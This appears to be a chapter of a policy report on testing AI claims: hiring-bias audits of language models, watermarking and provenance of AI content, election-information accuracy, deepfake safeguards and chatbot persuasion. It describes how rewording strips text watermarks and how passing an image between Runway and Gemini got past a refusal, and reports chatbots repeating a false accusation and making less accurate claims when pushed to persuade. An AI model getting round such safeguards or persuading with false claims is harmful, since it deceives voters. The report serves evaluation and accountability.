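Suppose past records describe 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women as successful hires. The formula gives each successful woman a weight of 1.25 and each successful man a weight of about 0.83, with smaller adjustments for everyone else. Both groups then have a weighted success rate of 25%, which makes the tool less likely to associate success with being male. If the records were accurate, the weights distort the data the tool learns from, and it may predict less well. If managers had underrated the women, the tool might predict better but could still appear less accurate when tested against the same records.

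Another method leaves the data alone and adds a penalty during training, so that the program minimizes

prediction error + λ × gap in selection rates

When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. A higher λ generally narrows the gap and increases the error. The developer has to train a new version for each value it tries, and the gap may widen again when different people apply. An employer that only leases the tool can't use this method.

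Changing the cut-offs takes less work because the model stays as it is. The employer could interview men who score above 70 and women who score above 64, with the two numbers chosen so that a quarter of each group is interviewed. To do this, the employer has to know each applicant's sex when deciding whom to interview. Since 1991, Title VII has also forbidden employers to use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, so the simplest technical fix is largely unavailable in American hiring. Employers can still lower the cut-off for everyone, which usually brings the impact ratio closer to 1, but they then have to interview more people.

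These costs give companies a reason to remove a feature that contributes to the gap between groups but adds little to the prediction, such as the employment gaps in the earlier example. Not every tool has such a feature. If removing a feature that contributes to the gap makes predictions noticeably worse, the company has to decide how much accuracy to give up, and a court may later have to decide whether business necessity justified keeping the feature.

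### Changing the name on a résumé

Researchers can run the same audit on a language model that ranks job applicants, but they usually begin with a different experiment. In the early 2000s the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers identical résumés under names typical of white or Black Americans and compared the responses. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the method for ChatGPT, presenting identical résumés under men's and women's names and asking, among other things, how qualified the candidate is. Paul and Nandy relied on the same principle when they probed a chatbot.

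Name swapping avoids the problem of missing data, because the researcher chooses each applicant's apparent group. But it mainly detects differences in treatment, so it can miss an unequal effect. A model that ignores names but gives lower scores to applicants with employment gaps would pass a name-swap test but could still fail the four-fifths rule with real applicants.

Earlier studies had suggested that a short instruction against bias could remove demographic differences. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether those experiments had been too simple by adding details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and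 Gemini 2.5 Flash, and open models such as Gemma-2 27B and Mistral-24B.

With the added details, interview rates differed by race or gender by up to 12%, and the anti-bias instructions no longer worked. Where differences appeared, the models favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. American law also protects white candidates and men, and the four-fifths rule covers them because it compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate. If the 12% is a gap in percentage points, the interview rates could be, for example, 30% and 18%, which give a ratio of 0.6, below the four-fifths threshold.

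The tilt toward women extends beyond American companies. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models with Japanese prompts, Japanese résumés and descriptions of Japanese companies. The models favored women in both finance and healthcare, slightly more strongly in finance. Telling them to disregard the candidate's name and gender did not remove the bias from any of the five. The paper concludes that a fix is unlikely to work unless it deals with the name itself. Hiding names would help, but Karvonen and Marks found that models could also infer demographics from subtler clues, such as the college a candidate attended.

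Karvonen and Marks had more success when they edited the models' internal workings. As a language model reads a résumé, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. They looked for the direction in which these lists shift when a candidate's apparent race or gender changes, then fixed the model's position along that direction at a neutral value. If h is the list of numbers, u is the direction (with length 1) and c is the neutral value, the edited list is

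h′ = h − (h · u)u + cu

The term (h · u) measures how far the list points along the direction. After the edit, every résumé has the same value along that direction, and the rest of the list is unchanged. The edit usually reduced the difference in interview rates to less than 1%, and always to less than 2.5%, while the models kept most of their performance. This is a strong result for hiring, but the edit requires access to the model's activations. An employer that rents a commercial model over the internet normally lacks that access and would depend on the developer to make the edit.

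### Verdicts for a screening tool and a chatbot

For a screening tool that does one job, the requirement that no group's impact ratio fall below 0.8 is *met*, provided the auditor has reliable group data and enough applicants. The test is simple, and developers can usually adjust a tool to pass it, although American law prohibits the easiest fix and the tool may lose some accuracy. Many employers in New York still fall short. More than half of the published audits contained a ratio below 0.8, and others lacked the data to show whether any ratio did. A tool that meets this requirement may still fail other measures of fairness, which conflict with it when base rates differ between groups.

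A general chatbot has no single group of applicants and no single decision to make, so nobody can calculate a selection rate until it is put to a particular use. Even within hiring, adding a company's name and a quota brought out bias that simpler tests had missed. Treating people differently may also be unfair in one use and appropriate in another. A model should not consider sex when it ranks accountants, but it may need to when someone asks about the symptoms of a heart attack. A test can therefore support a claim only about a particular model with particular instructions, used for a stated decision on a known population. If any of these change, the claim needs a new test.

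The demand that commercial chatbots treat job candidates alike regardless of their names is *testable but not met*, because instructions did not reliably remove the bias and customers generally can't edit the model. Fairness across every use of a chatbot is *not yet testable*.

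## Marking and detecting AI-made political content

Part of the demand for civic integrity is that people should be able to tell where political images, audio, video and text come from, which is a separate question from whether the content is true. A fabricated video of a candidate can mislead voters who would judge it differently if they knew that software had made it.

There are three main ways to determine where content came from. A signed provenance record accompanies a file and identifies the tool that made it. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in the content itself, which a matching detector can find. A classifier is used to estimate the origin from the content alone.

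### Signed provenance records

The leading format for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and users know it as Content Credentials. When a camera or AI program using this format creates an image, it writes a short record of what made the file. It adds a hash of the image, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the image, and then signs the record with a secret cryptographic key.

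Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and recompute the fingerprint to see whether it is the same. If both checks succeed, the record came from the holder of the secret key and the image has not changed since. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed record, which gives the file a history.

Such records are hard to forge but easy to lose. They are stored in the file's metadata, the information saved alongside the picture, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that converting or re-saving a file can strip them. A missing record therefore proves little, because the image may have come from an old camera, a program that doesn't support the standard, or a website that discarded the metadata. Text copied from a chat window has no metadata, so any mark has to be in the words.

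### The green-list test

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then draws one. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) shows how to hide a signal in these draws. At each step, a secret key and the preceding text select a random-looking "green list" containing a fixed share γ of the vocabulary. The program raises the score of every green token by δ before the model draws. Readers see no pattern because the list keeps changing.

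Raising the green tokens' scores by δ multiplies their odds against the other tokens by e^δ. If δ is 2, green tokens that had 25% of the probability rise to 71%. But if the only sensible next word is not green and has 99.9% of the probability, the green tokens rise only from 0.1% to 0.7%. Factual passages therefore carry a weaker signal than chatty ones. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) notes that a high δ makes the watermark more robust but degrades the text.

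To test a passage, the detector uses the key to reconstruct the lists and counts the green tokens. If g of T tokens are green, then

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count in unmarked text. With T = 200 and γ = 0.25, an unmarked passage should contain about 50 green tokens, give or take 6. A passage with 90 has a z of about 6.5, so a detector with a cut-off of 4 flags it as marked. If someone rewords it heavily and only 60 green tokens remain, z falls to about 1.6 and the detector misses it.

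Longer passages provide more evidence. At the original rate of 45% green tokens, z would reach 4 after about 75 tokens. At the 30% rate after rewording, z would reach 4 after about 1,200 tokens, far more than most social media posts contain.

The test treats the count of green tokens as normally distributed. Under that approximation, a cut-off of 4 wrongly flags about one unmarked text in 32,000, but the real rate is higher. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that false positives consistently exceeded the theoretical guarantee. For the 200-token example, an exact calculation gives about one in 16,000. That is still very low for a single text, but a platform that checked 100 million unmarked posts of this length would wrongly flag about 6,000.

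### SynthID-Text and Claude's watermark

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, changes how a program draws tokens from the model's probabilities without changing the probabilities. The program draws several candidates for the next token and scores each 0 or 1, using the key and the preceding few tokens. It then compares the candidates in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. It keeps the higher-scoring candidate in each pair, breaks ties at random, and repeats with new scores until one token is left. The detector recomputes the scores and checks whether high ones are more common than expected by chance.

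This watermark also needs the model to have more than one plausible next token. An unmarked token scores 1 half the time. When two different candidates compete in a round, the winner scores 1 three-quarters of the time, because it scores 0 only if both candidates do. When both candidates are the same token, the rate stays at one half.

Anthropic watermarks Claude's text with a version of SynthID-Text (*How Claude’s text watermark works*, 2026). In early December its list of models with text watermarks had 19 entries, but six of these may not carry the mark reliably when a customer changes the settings that control randomness. The company reports no effect on quality in its own tests. It also cites a trial in which DeepMind served marked text to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their ratings.

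A positive result means Claude probably contributed to the text, but not that Claude wrote it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) describes communications staff who write a press release themselves and have Claude tidy it up, which could give the release an AI signature. According to Anthropic, light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's word choices for the watermark to be detected, but a translation carries the mark because Claude chose every word. A candidate's own speech could therefore test positive if Claude translated it, while a false story that a person wrote without AI would not.

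Outsiders who lack the key struggle to confirm that a company's watermark exists. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried a published test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says it watermarks. None of the test's ten initial versions found a watermark, although the test worked on a local model marked with SynthID-Text. Experiments on the local model suggested a possible reason. SynthID-Text marks the choice of the next token after a given sequence only once. If the watermarking program also counts sequences in the user's prompt, it leaves the text unmarked in the places the test checks.

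A redesigned test found a large shift in Fable's word choices and much smaller ones in two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and its refusals were uneven, which broke a condition Desyatirikov had set in advance. An open model with no watermark also showed a shift as large as Fable's. Under the plan, the verdict was therefore "inconclusive". Anthropic later marked the other two models, and one of them then showed a similar shift, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation for Fable's shift.

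### Rewording and a theoretical limit

In *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025), Han and colleagues found that changes that preserved a text's meaning, such as rewording, could also make SynthID-Text's watermark significantly harder to detect. Their own scheme, which ties the watermark partly to meaning, withstood these changes better but not completely. Anthropic likewise says that Claude's watermark will probably survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

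Zhang and colleagues argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that no developer can avoid this weakness. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without noticeably lowering the quality of the content. Their proof that strong watermarks are impossible assumes two things about the attacker:

- The attacker can judge whether a version of the content is still a good response to the original request.
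- The attacker can make small changes that preserve quality often enough, and a series of such changes can lead to a wide range of other good responses.

Intuitively, a detector with few false positives has to treat most good responses as unmarked, so an attacker who can move freely among good responses will eventually reach an unmarked one. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the scheme.

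Defenders of watermarking can question both assumptions. Judging quality may be hard for a long, technical document, and when few good responses exist, the attacker has fewer ways to change the text without making it worse. They can also reply that a weak watermark is still useful. Earlier in 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people reword marked text and found that a detector could still recognize it after about 800 tokens on average, with a false positive rate of one in 100,000. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns a persistent attacker. Much political material comes from people who don't try to hide its origin, and a weak watermark can identify their work.

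### Classifiers and rare fakes

A classifier learns from examples of human and AI-made content, then scores how likely each new item is to be AI-made. In text, it picks up patterns such as words and sentence structures that a model uses often. It doesn't need the developer's cooperation, so it can be used on content from models that don't mark their output. But these patterns change with each new model, so a classifier that was accurate on last year's models may not be accurate on newer ones.

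Text classifiers have improved since 2023, when OpenAI withdrew one that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Jabarian and Imas reported in 2025 that Pangram, a commercial detector, made almost no errors of either kind on medium and long passages.

Classifiers also face the base-rate problem. Suppose that one catches 90% of AI-made items, has a false positive rate of 1% and checks 100,000 items:

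| Share of items that are AI-made | AI-made items flagged | Genuine items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,500 | 950 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 450 | 995 | 31% |

An election official who removed everything the classifier flagged in the second case would take down more than twice as many genuine items as fakes. For 95% of flagged items to be fake at that base rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 4,200. Watermark detection can reach such rates on long enough text, but only for text from models that add watermarks.

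### Labeling laws in the EU, China and California

By December 2026, the main duties in the EU, China and California were in force, except for two that start in early 2027:

| Rule | Who has the duty | What they must do | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of systems released since August 2, 2026 | Mark output so that software can detect it | August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of older systems | The same | December 2, 2026 |
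| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Organizations and professionals that use AI | Label deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest | August 2, 2026 |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Providers that signed | Make watermark detectors work across companies | February 2, 2027 |
| China's labeling measures | Providers and platforms | Add visible labels and hidden metadata, and check uploads for them | September 1, 2025 |
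| California's AI Transparency Act | Large providers | Put hidden disclosures in images, audio and video, and offer a free detector | August 2, 2026 |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Large platforms | Show provenance data to users and not knowingly strip it | January 1, 2027 |

Article 50 has exceptions that matter in politics. According to the European Commission, public-interest text needs no visible label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A campaign could therefore publish an AI-written article without a label once its staff had checked it, although the provider's hidden watermark should remain. Satire and other evidently creative works still need disclosure, but in a form that does not spoil the work (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The maximum fine for violations is €15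 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that, under the code of practice, images, audio and video generally need at least two kinds of machine-readable mark, such as signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text needs only a watermark, and passages under 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) need none, which exempts most short political posts. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories to the code by November 18, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

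The code also requires a detector that is normally free, with unlimited free access for regulators, the media, fact-checkers and independent researchers. Anthropic offers anyone a free tool that checks files for its Content Credentials. Anthropic's text detector was still in private preview in early December, open only to some businesses and to eligible organizations such as newsrooms and regulators, so ordinary voters could not use it.

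Each company's watermark has its own key, so someone who doesn't know which model produced a picture may have to try several detectors. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, says fact-checkers have to upload images to each company's system by hand. The code's 2027 duty is meant to spare them this, for example by having one service forward a query to the right detector.

AI companies marked their output unevenly when the European rules began. Search Engine Journal's *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* reported in August that Google marked text from its Gemini app and website, while OpenAI listed marks for images and audio but none for text.

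California's transparency act doesn't cover text, but China's measures do. Under China's measures, if a platform finds hidden metadata identifying an upload as AI-made, it must tell users. If it finds only other signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI-made.

### Whether labels survive on platforms

A mark helps voters only if the platform preserves it and tells them what it indicates. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people look. The same month, the publication Indicator reported a larger test in which platforms correctly labeled only about 30% of 516 AI-made posts.

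Both tests predate the European marking duty and California's rule for platforms, so platforms may do better now. But in both tests, the record was lost after the developer had attached it. Any platform that can read the record could display it, because the standard is open and verification software already exists.

### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising, counted AI-made ads during the 2026 midterm campaigns. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) put spending on them at at least $19.7 million in May. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reported 220 ads and over $137 million in spending up to October 11, compared with less than $50,000 for the whole 2024 cycle. Republicans and groups aligned with them sponsored 81% of the ads.

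In Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), only 27% of the ads identified as using AI carried an AI disclaimer. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers found ads through news reports, their own monitoring and a search for disclaimers. That search finds only ads that disclose AI, while undisclosed ads with subtle AI effects are easy to miss.

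No general federal law requires political ads to disclose their use of AI, but more than 30 states have some law on the subject. WashU Law's *Political Media* explains that California requires political committees to use a set disclaimer and that Minnesota bans some deepfakes of candidates even when they are labeled. Boston 25 News' *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that 29% of the AI ads in states with a disclosure law carried a disclaimer, compared with 32% in states without one, so the laws had no visible effect on disclosure. The comparison is rough, because some laws cover only deepfakes of candidates and others may have passed after an ad ran.

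Enforcement has barely begun. Oregon began investigating a congressional candidate's videos in what OPB (2026) describes as a test case for a two-year-old law. In New York, the Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections about ads by the Republican candidate for governor, Bruce Blakeman. These cases depend little on better detectors, because an advertiser knows whether it used AI and its name usually appears on the ad. A regulator can therefore ask for production records and fine a campaign that hid its use of AI.

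Disclaimers also vary in how informative they are. One realistic video of a Senate candidate had the words "AI-generated" in a corner, in an "easy-to-miss font" (The Express Tribune, 2026). In Oklahoma, an ad for a candidate for governor disclosed that it used AI but not how, according to Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026). Another ad with a disclaimer showed the Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Death to America". A viewer who noticed the disclaimer would know that software had made the scene, but might still believe something false about him.

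### Cooperative developers and adversaries

The narrow requirement is *met* for a developer who cooperates, because current methods can mark unedited files and reasonably long text so that the matching detector finds the mark with very few false positives. The wider requirement, that a voter who sees the content on a platform can tell where it came from, is *testable but not met*. Platforms have removed or hidden the marks, short posts often carry none, and text detectors are not open to everyone.

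The requirement is also *testable but not met* when an adversary uses an open model, which anyone can download and run. The developer can supply a marking program, but the person running the model decides whether to use it. Researchers have trained watermarks into the models themselves, but someone who controls a model could remove the watermark with further training, and the theoretical limit would still apply. A classifier can still provide leads, but it is least reliable where fakes are rare. Campaigns and news organizations can get around part of the problem by digitally signing their genuine recordings, so that voters can confirm these are authentic even when nobody can prove that another video is fake.

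## Testing chatbots on elections and persuasion

A voter who knows that a chatbot wrote an answer still needs to know whether the answer is right. Surveys disagree on how many voters face this problem. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, puts the share of American adults who have used AI for election information at between 8% and 40%, depending on how the survey asks. "Civic integrity" is too broad to test directly, but this part of the demand can be split into four requirements:

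- A chatbot gives correct information about voting and candidates.
- An AI tool refuses to fabricate evidence about an election.
- A chatbot does not persuade people by improper means.
- A chatbot treats political sides even-handedly.

### Correct voting information

Researchers test a chatbot's accuracy by asking it voters' questions and comparing its answers with official rules and records. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit that studies democracy, did this with seven chatbots before the US midterms of November 3, 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

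Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, reported a much higher figure. It tested eight models and found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers to election questions, according to the news agency AFP. Two other groups also got different results. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the London-based Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), covers six models with 400 prompts each. States United's *AI and Elections* covers only ChatGPT and Google's AI answers.

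| Study | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| IFPG | Outdated or inaccurate answer on voting logistics | 13.9% |
| IFPG | Clear factual error, all questions | 5.1% |
| IFPG | Clear error or misleading claim, all questions | 10.9% |
| ISD | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate answer to a general question in English | 29% |
| ISD | Answer that could meaningfully mislead a voter | 12% |
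| Forum AI | At least one factual error | Almost 40% |
| States United | Verifiable factual error | 0% |

The closest match to Forum AI's 40% is IFPG's 5.1%, because both cover election questions in general and count answers that contain a factual error. Part of the remaining gap may come from how closely the researchers checked each answer. If they check k claims in an answer, and each claim independently has a probability e of being wrong, the share of answers with at least one error is

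1 − (1 − e)^k

If e is 2%, checking three claims per answer would find errors in about 6% of answers, and checking 25 would find them in about 40%. Forum AI apparently checked details such as quotations, since it reported that chatbots attributed the wrong words to people "hundreds of times". This is only a possible explanation, however. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) notes that AFP reported neither the number of questions nor the scoring method.

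A study's results also depend on which chatbots it tests. IFPG's test would have found far fewer clear errors without Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, which made three out of every four. On questions about voting, a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

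States United's finding of no errors in its 2026 retest is encouraging but narrow. CyberScoop reports that the retest covered three states, and that error rates in 2025 were 6.9% for Google's AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT. Even if a sample of 300 answers contains no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%. States United adds that correct answers were often incomplete. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election site in only 39.4% of its answers, and Google's AI in 55.6%.

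### Testing the product that voters use

Anthropic objected that IFPG had run part of its study through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions to a model without using the consumer app. The company told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that an internal study comparing the API with the web version had found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's handling of election questions and was still refining it.

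The argument that testing a model doesn't show how its public app behaves dates back at least to the 2024 primaries. After researchers found that answers from Meta's Llama 2 included the claim that Californians could vote by text message, Meta replied that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that its public chatbot mostly sent people to official sources, according to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*. The objection is reasonable in principle, since an app adds instructions and tools that can change an answer. A developer that raises this objection could settle the matter by letting researchers test the app at scale.

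The Princeton researchers got around the problem by testing ChatGPT through users' own accounts. Just before the midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent a set of questions and recorded the replies. The team repeated the test with 167 users about a week after the vote. *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (CITP Blog, 2026) reports that before the election, 78% of answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit whose official voting information OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but none did afterwards. The researchers put the second round of questions in the past tense, which may explain some of the change. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot that passes a test in October may not pass it before a local election the following spring.

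### The Talarico video

On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video posted online showed a supposed former student accusing James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of sexual misconduct. The accusation was unfounded, and the video was probably made with AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a group tied to Russia and known for fake whistleblowers.

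The next morning NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview (the summary above its search results) and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim. AI Overview cited sources that did not mention any such accusation. Google later said its systems had quickly updated to show the latest reporting. Microsoft said little reliable information had existed at the time, and that Copilot identified the claim as fabricated after more became available. AFP tried the tools after fact-checkers had widely debunked the video, and by then the tools cited the fact-checkers.

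Both companies' replies describe a data void, a period when people are searching for a subject and nobody reliable has written about it yet. A chatbot that searches the web is most exposed to false stories then. Ordinary accuracy tests usually miss the problem because they need an established answer to score against. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that used 30 false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, which had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. Chatbots debunked about three-quarters of them and did better than traditional search results, though many of the stories had been around long enough for someone to refute them.

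People can also fill the void on purpose. Caucus AI, an independent research project, set up fake campaign websites under candidates' names. Within 48 hours, chatbots were citing one that had cost $12, according to Uno TV's *Revelan que la IA citó fuentes erróneas al responder búsquedas* (2026). The project also found that anonymous AI-made voter guides appeared in 18% of ChatGPT's election answers in September, up from 7% in the period to August. A better test would measure how long chatbots take to stop repeating harmless false claims planted on new sites, and would give credit to a chatbot that said it had found only one thin source.

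### Fabricated election evidence

*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of AI tools that the Brennan Center for Justice, a nonpartisan law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026 and again in October. The researchers first wrote to six chatbots as election deniers might, claiming, for example, that someone had rigged the voting machines. All six declined to endorse the claims, even when pressed, but they made some factual errors. Claude, for instance, said that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

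The tools handled requests for images, audio and video much worse. Every tool tested produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and an official-looking federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers showed chatbots the fakes and asked whether they were authentic, most of the chatbots answered wrongly, even about images they had generated. They failed again after California's requirement to offer a free detector took effect, perhaps because a chatbot may look at a picture without consulting a detector.

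The October retest found that some safeguards had become stronger and others weaker. ChatGPT now answered election-fraud prompts with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting, with some garbled text, after refusing to make one in April. One tool's refusal can also be easy to undo with another. Runway, an image and video tool, drew the requested scene of someone tampering with mail but left out the ballots, and Gemini added them when asked.

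These tests show that a determined user can get a fake image, but a requirement must also state how often such attempts may succeed. If a tool refuses 95% of such requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers should therefore report success after a stated number of attempts and include attempts that pass an image from one tool to another. They should also count refusals of legitimate requests, such as a county's request for a picture of a ballot box to use in training.

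Testing a model's answers to single prompts cannot detect some fabrication. In October OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets. A request for a journalist's biography or a news article looks ordinary, but the operatives used the results to commit fraud, which a company can detect by monitoring accounts.

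### How far chatbots persuade people

A requirement on persuasion is harder to write, because campaigns, teachers and friends all persuade people legitimately. Researchers can at least measure how much a conversation changes someone's opinion. Participants usually rate a candidate or a policy from 0 to 100, talk with a chatbot and rate it again, and the researchers compare their ratings with those of a control group.

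Two large studies of chatbot persuasion appeared in December 2025. In *Nature*, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Among about 2,300 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points. In *Science*, a British team tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Further training for persuasiveness raised a model's effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by up to 27%.

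Several members of that team then compared chatbots with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed UK policies by text with either a person or an AI model. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and the best performers won cash prizes of up to £1,000.

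| Persuader | Effect compared with a non-political chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

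The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when claims were false, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the partner had lied. Training a model only to persuade therefore does little to reward accuracy. The *Science* study found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. This loss is probably avoidable, because some models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. Anyone who measures persuasiveness should also report accuracy.

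### Information, manipulation and votes

A large shift in opinion is not evidence of manipulation, since people may change their minds because they learned something true, such as what a policy costs. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that chatbots "come up with facts or factual claims and are just good clear explainers." The UK AI Security Institute found that people who used chatbots to look up political issues learned about as much as those who used search engines. But someone who moves even two points because of an invented statistic has been deceived.

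Manipulation usually means influencing people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgment. OpenAI's midterm policy, as quoted by NPR, comes close to this definition when it says ChatGPT should not "conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge them in a particular direction". Testers can count false claims, but a chatbot can also mislead people by selecting which true statements to make, and deciding which omitted facts were relevant takes political judgment. It is also unclear whether 37 accurate claims in 14 minutes inform people or overwhelm them.

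A shift in attitudes during an experiment does not translate directly into votes. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, no effect remained after about four and a half months. The participants had also agreed to take part, while many voters would never spend 14 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot. If a campaign persuaded 2% of the electorate to have such a conversation and won over 5% of them, it would gain 0.1% of the electorate. That would matter only in a very close race, and the campaign's opponent may be doing the same.

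Reach may therefore matter more than skill, and developers have some control over reach. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) prohibits using the company's products for "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The policy does not cover a campaign that runs an open model on its own computers.

### The demand for political neutrality

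In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". That December, the White House budget office issued guidance directing agencies to write the principles into their contracts. The order covers government purchases, not the chatbots voters use at home. It set no numerical limit on bias, and vendors could meet part of it by disclosing documents such as a model's instructions and evaluations.

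Developers have also written their own tests. Anthropic's, published in November 2025, uses 1,350 pairs of opposed requests, such as one for an essay in favor of the Democrats' health policy and another in favor of the Republicans', and checks whether both get equally helpful treatment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%. OpenAI's test, from October 2025, used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It checked for signs of bias such as one-sided coverage or the model presenting a political opinion as its own. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in actual use showed political bias. Both companies used one of their own models to do the grading. Campbell Brown, who runs Forum AI, complained that AI companies evaluate themselves, according to Infobae.

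The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that in Forum AI's May study, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left when they gave biased answers, while Grok mostly leaned right.

The Princeton team looked for bias that a test without users cannot detect. ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations, so two people may get different answers to the same question. Each participant asked every question twice with memory on and twice with it off, and two AI judges rated the answers from −3 (favors Democrats) to +3 (favors Republicans). Before the election, memory moved answers toward the user's own party by a small amount, 0.10 standard deviations on average. An answer with memory was at least a point closer to the user's party 19% of the time and at least a point further away 14% of the time.

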